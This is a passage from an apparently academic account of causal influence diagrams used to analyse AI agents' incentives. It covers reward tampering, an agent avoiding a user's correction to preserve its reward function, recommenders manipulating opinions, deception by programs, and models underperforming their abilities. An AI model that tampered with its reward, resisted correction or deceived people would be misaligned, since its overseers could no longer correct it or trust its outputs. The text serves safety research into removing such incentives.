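$$\max_{\pi,\,g} E_\pi[U_g] > \max_\pi E_\pi[U],$$

where $g$ is any new function for $X$ that uses the same inputs as the old one. The graph allows this exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Without such a path, a change in $X$ could reach utility only through an observation that an optimal policy can ignore.

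Everitt and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2019 with an app that recommends how much a user should eat to become fit. The app can't observe her physical activity, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. Increasing her activity would improve her fitness directly. Better tracker software would also help, by making the step count more accurate and the advice better informed. Her activity and the software both have value of control, though the software affects her fitness through the app's decision. Improving an estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count would not help.

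The user's dirty gym clothes show the difference between information and control. They are evidence that she has exercised, so data about them could help the app, but dirtying them some other way would not make her fitter.

Value of control can greatly overstate what an agent will try to do. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it cannot make that happen. The recommender's graph likewise allows value of control for the user's original opinions, which she formed before the recommender showed her anything.

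### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can affect the variable with its decision, and that the effect matters for utility. To separate this effect from everything else the decision does, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when the agent follows its policy as usual but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ and an alternative decision $d$, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

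$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

For the moderate user, the optimal policy shows polarising posts and gets 9 clicks. Let $d$ be neutral posts. The left side then describes a user who sees polarising posts but keeps the opinions she would have had after neutral ones, and she clicks 6 times. Since 6 is not 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on her influenced opinions. Neutral posts would get 8 clicks, so polarising posts are worth showing only because they change her opinions.

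The graph allows this incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$. If none leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ does not affect $U$. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

The table applies the four tests to both examples. "Yes" means that the graph allows the incentive for some choice of functions and noise.

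| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade predictor** | | | | |
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Actual grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Recommender** | | | | |
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
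| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition of an instrumental incentive includes cases where the agent does not make its decision for the sake of the effect on $X$, although the word "instrumental" suggests that it does. Suppose polarising posts got 12 clicks from moderate users and only 9 from extreme ones. They would average 10.5 and still beat neutral posts. If the user's opinions were held at moderate, they would average 12 instead of 10.5, so the incentive is present. But the changes in her opinions now reduce the recommender's clicks, and it shows polarising posts despite them. Everitt and colleagues mention a definition of intention by Max Kleiman-Weiner and others that includes only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does. They consider it more refined but not fully formalised.

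The definition also requires every arrow to be causal. Suppose polarising posts made every user extreme. The designers would then never see how a moderate user reacts to polarising posts, and they could explain all their data without an arrow from opinions to clicks, by assuming that polarising posts attract 12 clicks whatever the user's opinions. The two graphs predict the same clicks under every policy, but only the one with the arrow allows an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. To decide between the graphs, the designers would need to change opinions without changing the posts, or change the posts without changing opinions.

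### Changing the recommender's objective

The recommender has an incentive to influence opinions only if the graph has an arrow from posts to opinions and another from opinions to the reward. The designers can do little about the first arrow, because what people read affects what they think, but they choose the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, calculated by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The utility node then has arrows from the posts and the model of opinions, and there is no path to it from influenced opinions.

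In the example, the predictor assumes a moderate user, so it predicts 8 clicks for neutral posts and 6 for polarising ones. The optimal policy is now to show neutral posts. The recommender still has a reason to show posts the user would like, but the company gets one fewer actual click per session.

The graph does not guarantee this result. If the designers train the click predictor on users who have been reading polarising posts for weeks, it may predict 9 clicks for such posts, and the recommender will show them again. Influenced opinions still have no path to the reward, but the prediction now acts as a proxy for those opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on data from users who each saw only one post.

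Removing the incentive also does not protect the user from side effects. If the posts that best suit her original opinions happen to make those opinions more extreme, the recommender gains nothing by avoiding the posts.

### What a positive test means

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if a negative result means that no model with this graph has the incentive, and complete if a positive result means that at least one does. If the graph is correct, designers can therefore rule out an incentive after a negative result, but after a positive result they still need to investigate whether their system has it.

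A small change to the recommender's numbers illustrates the gap. If extreme users clicked on polarising posts 7 times instead of 12, those posts would average 6.5 clicks, and the optimal policy would show neutral ones. Users click on neutral posts 8 times whatever their opinions, so both sides of the formula would equal 8 and the incentive would disappear. The graph would not change, so the test would still be positive.

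To prove completeness, the researchers had to construct, for every graph that passes the test, a model with the incentive. This is easy for instrumental control. Each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is set to zero, so the decision reaches utility through $X$ unchanged.

Value of information is harder, because evidence about utility has no value unless it can change the decision. Everitt and colleagues found that an earlier proof had missed this step. In their own models, the agent must guess the result of a hidden coin flip. In the simplest case, $X$ is that result, and observing it raises the chance of a correct guess from one half to one. When the path contains a collider, the agent sees a second coin and a signal that shows only whether the two coins match, and it needs both observations to improve its guess.

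### Several decisions

All these definitions assume a single decision. That covers a classifier or a one-off recommendation, and it can cover a longer task if choosing a whole policy at the start is treated as the decision. But many systems observe and act repeatedly, and their designers may want to know what is useful at each step.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended the value-of-information test to several decisions. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order such that each one's best rule does not depend on which rules the earlier ones followed. Diagrams with no-forgetting always qualify, but the one for the two managers who chose a product's design and advertising separately does not.

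The analyst deletes a nonrequisite arrow into a decision, then rechecks the others, because each deletion can make another arrow nonrequisite. She stops when no nonrequisite arrows remain, and the order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen had shown in 2000 that the deleted arrows have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that any remaining arrow from a chance node into a decision has positive value in some model.

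The coin-guessing proof fails here because a later decision can make an earlier one's observation unnecessary. If coin $X$ determines which of two answers is right, and a later decision that also sees $X$ gives the answer, the earlier decision has no need to see $X$. To give it a reason to look, the researchers add a task that only the earlier decision can set up. For example, the earlier decision chooses which of two other coins to reveal to the later decision. The later decision names one of these coins and reports how it landed, earning one point if the report is correct and another if $X$ indicates the coin it named. If the earlier decision sees $X$, it reveals the coin $X$ indicates and the pair earn 2 points. Otherwise, they average at most 1.75.

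The theorem does not cover arrows from earlier decisions, where the test can give a false alarm. For example, a driver who always parks in the same place does not need to remember where she parked today, even though her best route back depends on it.

Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the test to a machine that receives suggested actions from a human and does not observe its reward directly. They showed that the human's suggestions can have value of information at each step, which formalises an earlier claim that such a machine can learn about its reward from the orders it receives. They left extending response and instrumental control incentives to future work.

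### Optimal policies and correct graphs

The tests describe optimal policies, but training may not find one. If the recommender never tries polarising posts during training, it cannot learn that they increase clicks. Carey and colleagues therefore call the tests' predictions imperfect and assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The predictions should improve as systems become more capable, so the method is more useful for anticipating problems than for explaining a weak system's behaviour.

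*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives already present in a given causal graph. But like Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments, the analysis uses a normative theory to make predictions, and only experiments can confirm them.

The graph also has to be correct. Designers know some of its arrows for certain, because they choose what the system observes and what they reward. This gives them an advantage over most users of causal models, but they know much less about how posts affect opinions. A graph can't easily represent causal relationships that change over time, and it doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so an incentive worth a thousandth of a click per session looks the same as one worth a thousand clicks.

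A missing arrow is the most dangerous mistake because it can make the graph falsely reassuring. The 2019 paper mentions that a player can make the game *Super Mario* run arbitrary computer code with the right sequence of moves. A designer drawing a graph of the game would probably leave out the arrow from the moves to the program that keeps the score. Everitt and colleagues therefore advised paying attention to variables that would be valuable to control, even when the graph shows no way for the agent to reach them.

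## Causal influence diagrams applied to AI systems

An agent trained to maximise reward can gain more from controlling the reward itself than from controlling almost any other variable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has reason to interfere with the process that rewards it, and how designers can remove that reason.

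### Tampering with the reward function

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a board. The designers intend a reward of +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but the program starts with the two values reversed. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also flip the sign of either value by stepping on certain other squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and push everything into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it gets 2 at every step, although the designers intended 0.

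The diagram contains two kinds of path from an act to a reward:

- act → next state of the board → reward
- act → next reward function → reward

The second path gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on its reward function. The designers may be unable to stop a capable agent from altering the function, but they can change what the agent maximises. Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function at that step. A standard agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent at step $k$ should instead judge all future states by its current reward function, which means maximising $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$.

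This closes the direct path but leaves a longer one: act → next reward function → next act → later state → reward. The next reward function will guide the agent's next act, so the agent does better by its present function if nobody changes that function. On the board, the agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Omohundro had predicted that machines would protect their goals in this way. In the diagram, the incentive depends on the arrow from the next reward function to the next act. Designers can remove that arrow from the agent's planning by having the agent plan as if its present function will govern all its later acts, even though the user may change the function.

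Two other designs make the agent maximise something it cannot influence:

| What the agent maximises | Remaining incentive on the reward function or the user's data | What it does on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from whatever function is in force | Change the function | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
| Reward by its present function, allowing for later changes | Preserve the function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
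| Reward by its present function, ignoring later changes | None | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward, inferred from what the user tells it | Make the user's data more informative | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Reward by the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Make the function more informative about that choice | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

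An incentive to gain information is usually welcome, but an agent could satisfy it by forcibly interrogating the user. The designers also have to supply the prior and likelihood that the agent uses to infer the intended reward from what the user says. If they get the likelihood wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function avoids this problem, but it has no reason to protect that function from accidents.

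The third row has no incentive only because two arrows are missing from the diagram. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's acts, and the reward for a state must not depend on which function is in force when the agent reaches it. The first condition can easily fail. For example, if other people can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

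### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In a second version of the board, the function's only input is the image from the agent's camera, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. The path now runs from act to camera to observation to reward.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of acts and observations, so that designers can withhold reward after the agent visits the square with the pictures. In principle this always works if some fixed policy reliably performs the task, because designers could reward only that policy. But if they can write such a reward function, they can usually program the policy directly.

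In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed the more practical remedy of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that covers its lens still has to predict what it will see once the lens is clear, so its beliefs have to keep track of the real diamonds. The agent must also plan as if it will keep forming beliefs the way it does now, or it may gain by protecting that process from improvement. Finally, the reward must be based on a correct reading of the agent's beliefs, which is difficult with a neural network whose internal states nobody fully understands.

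These results concern incentives in small, fully specified models. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to build practical training algorithms from them and test whether those algorithms prevent tampering.

### Ignoring one effect of an act

The same approach can protect other things besides the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. Designers find it hard to say what these should be, and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The proposed agent maximises

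$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the utility of act $a$ if the delicate variable $Z$ took the value it would have had under a default act $\bar a$. In the recommender example with invented clicks, this means scoring polarising posts as if the user's opinions had stayed moderate. Those posts then earn 6 clicks instead of 9, and neutral posts win with 8.

In another example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay there whatever the agent does, so pushing would not increase its calculated reward, and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

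Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their preferences somewhat. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are also harmless. The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened under the default act. For more than one step, experiments alone cannot provide this estimate, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

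### A definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used causal models in 2023 to define deception. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false statement that the first agent does not believe. They infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, much as Savage did, by asking whether the agent acts as it would if it had observed that the statement was true.

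Suppose a program sells a used car with a faulty gearbox and tells the buyer that the car is sound. If the program has acted on the fault elsewhere, for example by refusing to offer a guarantee, it does not believe its own statement. Whether it deceives the buyer then depends on whether it made the statement to change the buyer's belief.

A causal influence diagram can sometimes show that an agent did not intentionally cause an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can do so only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A program rewarded for each sale has such a path through the buyer's belief. If a program's reward doesn't depend on anything the buyer believes or does, there is no such path, and a false statement is an error or a side effect. A path doesn't prove intention, so someone still has to examine the program's policy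 when there is one.

### When to draw a decision node

All these analyses start from a diagram in which someone has already labelled one variable a decision and another a utility. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed an experimental test for those labels. They define agents as systems that would choose a different policy if their actions had different consequences.

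Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start going left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

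The test can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm and prove that it recovers the correct diagram if agents respond optimally to every change and the experimenter can make all the necessary changes.

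The result depends on what is included in the system. A thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Likewise, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify. If a user's prompt says that the consequences of an action have changed and the model acts differently, it seems to pass the test for that change.

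Drawing the wrong nodes can hide an incentive. In a common training method, a "critic" predicts the reward of each possible act and an "actor" picks the act with the highest prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that someone might reasonably draw only the critic as an agent. Its utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and no path from its decision to that utility passes through the state of the world, so the diagram shows no incentive to influence the world. Yet the system as a whole plainly acts to influence the world. The agent-finding algorithm identifies two agents here, but the incentive tests from *Agent Incentives* cover only diagrams with one. If the actor and critic are drawn together as a single agent, the diagram shows the incentive to influence the world.

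### Measuring goal-directedness

This test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. For a given utility function, they consider the most random policy that achieves each attainable level of expected utility. For a single decision, such a policy chooses act $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta E[U \mid d]}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more competent pursuit of the goal. They pick the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's behaviour and compare the logarithmic score of the resulting predictions with that of a uniform guess.

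Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the measure is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from systematically working against it.

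MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a board of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

The measure partly answers the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility. An analyst can restrict the utility to results in the world, such as who has the cheese, and exclude the acts themselves. Without that restriction, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

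A test of language models therefore needs results outside the text. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that required them to gather information, make a mental effort and carry out a plan. They measured each model's abilities on subtasks and used these to predict how well it could do on the whole task. For example, a model that measures blocks accurately when that is its only job, but builds a tower from careless measurements, has an ability that it isn't using. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. The method is useful for separating effort from ability, but it assumes that the subtasks capture everything the whole task requires. It also measures pursuit of a goal that the tester assigned, so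 a low score doesn't rule out strong pursuit of a different one.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Other results concern what an agent must know to succeed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They do this by recovering the model from the agent's choices.

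Suppose a program gets a point for correctly predicting whether a machine will fail. Left alone, the machine fails with probability 0.8. The experimenter tells the program that with probability $1 - q$ someone has made failure impossible. The best prediction is "fail" as long as $0.8q$ exceeds one half, so an optimal program switches at $q = 0.625$. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the 0.8. If the experimenter then oils every machine and the program switches at $q = 0.833$ instead, it must have learned that oiling lowers the chance of failure to 0.6. If oil were only a sign of good maintenance, the switching point would stay at 0.625.

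The theorem has strong conditions. The agent must respond optimally to every mixture of such interventions, on every variable that affects utility, and its decision must not influence the environment. The last condition allows prediction and classification but excludes a recommender that changes its users' opinions. The result also fails for a few finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and never its average. Optimality is less critical, because a causal model can still be recovered from an agent that falls slightly short of the best policy. The model's errors are then roughly proportional to the shortfall, and it may lack weak causal links.

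*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and others, covers agents that do change their environment. It considers an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals nearly as well as possible. An observer can offer the agent a choice between two goals, for example that a door opens at most $r$ times in 100 pushes, or that it opens more than $r$ times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first as $r$ rises past about 30, it is acting on a probability of about 30% that a push opens the door. SRI's interviewers found a manager's probability in much the same way, by adjusting the red sector of the wheel.

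Savage's theorem also derives an agent's beliefs from its choices, but it requires only that the choices be consistent, so the beliefs can be badly wrong. Richens and his co-authors assume that the agent succeeds, and conclude that its model is approximately accurate. The agent has to succeed over several steps, because they also show that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without learning these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cover both conditions.

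The theorems show that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. They do not show where the model is in the network or that the agent explicitly consults it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem in support of training language models explicitly to predict how an environment will respond. This support is only indirect, because the theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent already has such a model, however the agent was trained. Experiments are needed to determine whether explicit training helps.

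### From the diagram to a real system

The measure of goal-directedness and the world-model theorems allow for imperfect agents, but the incentive tests assume an optimal policy. There is no comparable result on how close to optimal a system must be before it acts on an incentive in its graph. This matters less to a designer who wants to rule out tampering, because if tampering offers no advantage under the objective, an imperfect agent gains nothing from it either.

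A more serious objection is that the incentives in a diagram may differ from the goals a trained network has learned. Everitt and colleagues analysed only the objective that training rewards and set aside the possibility that the network learns a different one. A network rewarded for collecting diamonds might have learned to collect shiny objects, and the diagram would not show this. Removing the path to the reward function is still worthwhile, since training will then not reward tampering, but it does not establish what the network has learned. MacDermott and colleagues hope eventually to measure goal-directedness towards variables inside the network, which would be more direct evidence.

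The analyst also has to choose the variables, as with Savage's small worlds. If the analyst leaves out the cheese, Kenton's algorithm will label the mouse's position as its utility. Kenton and colleagues advise including every variable that people care about or an agent might use, provided someone can measure it and change it separately from the others. This advice rules out careless diagrams, but many different diagrams still satisfy it. For example, a language model's developers may train it first to predict text, then to please human raters, and then to solve problems with checkable answers. An analyst could draw a different utility node for each stage, and no single diagram clearly describes the finished model.

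Even an agreed graph can be ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues returned to the recommender that maximises *predicted* clicks, in which the 2021 analysis had found no incentive to influence opinions. If the company fits the click predictor to past users, a change in how people respond to polarising posts will change the predictor and therefore the policy. By Kenton's test, the recommender then influences opinions in a goal-directed way, though the arrows between posts, opinions and predicted clicks have not changed. They see this as a reason to doubt incentive analysis unless the rules governing the other variables are independent, and they suggest drawing those rules as extra nodes.

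The extra nodes make the disagreement testable, because an experimenter can change how simulated users respond to posts, retrain the recommender and see whether its policy changes. This is practical for a small recommender, but with a large language model each comparison could require another expensive training run.
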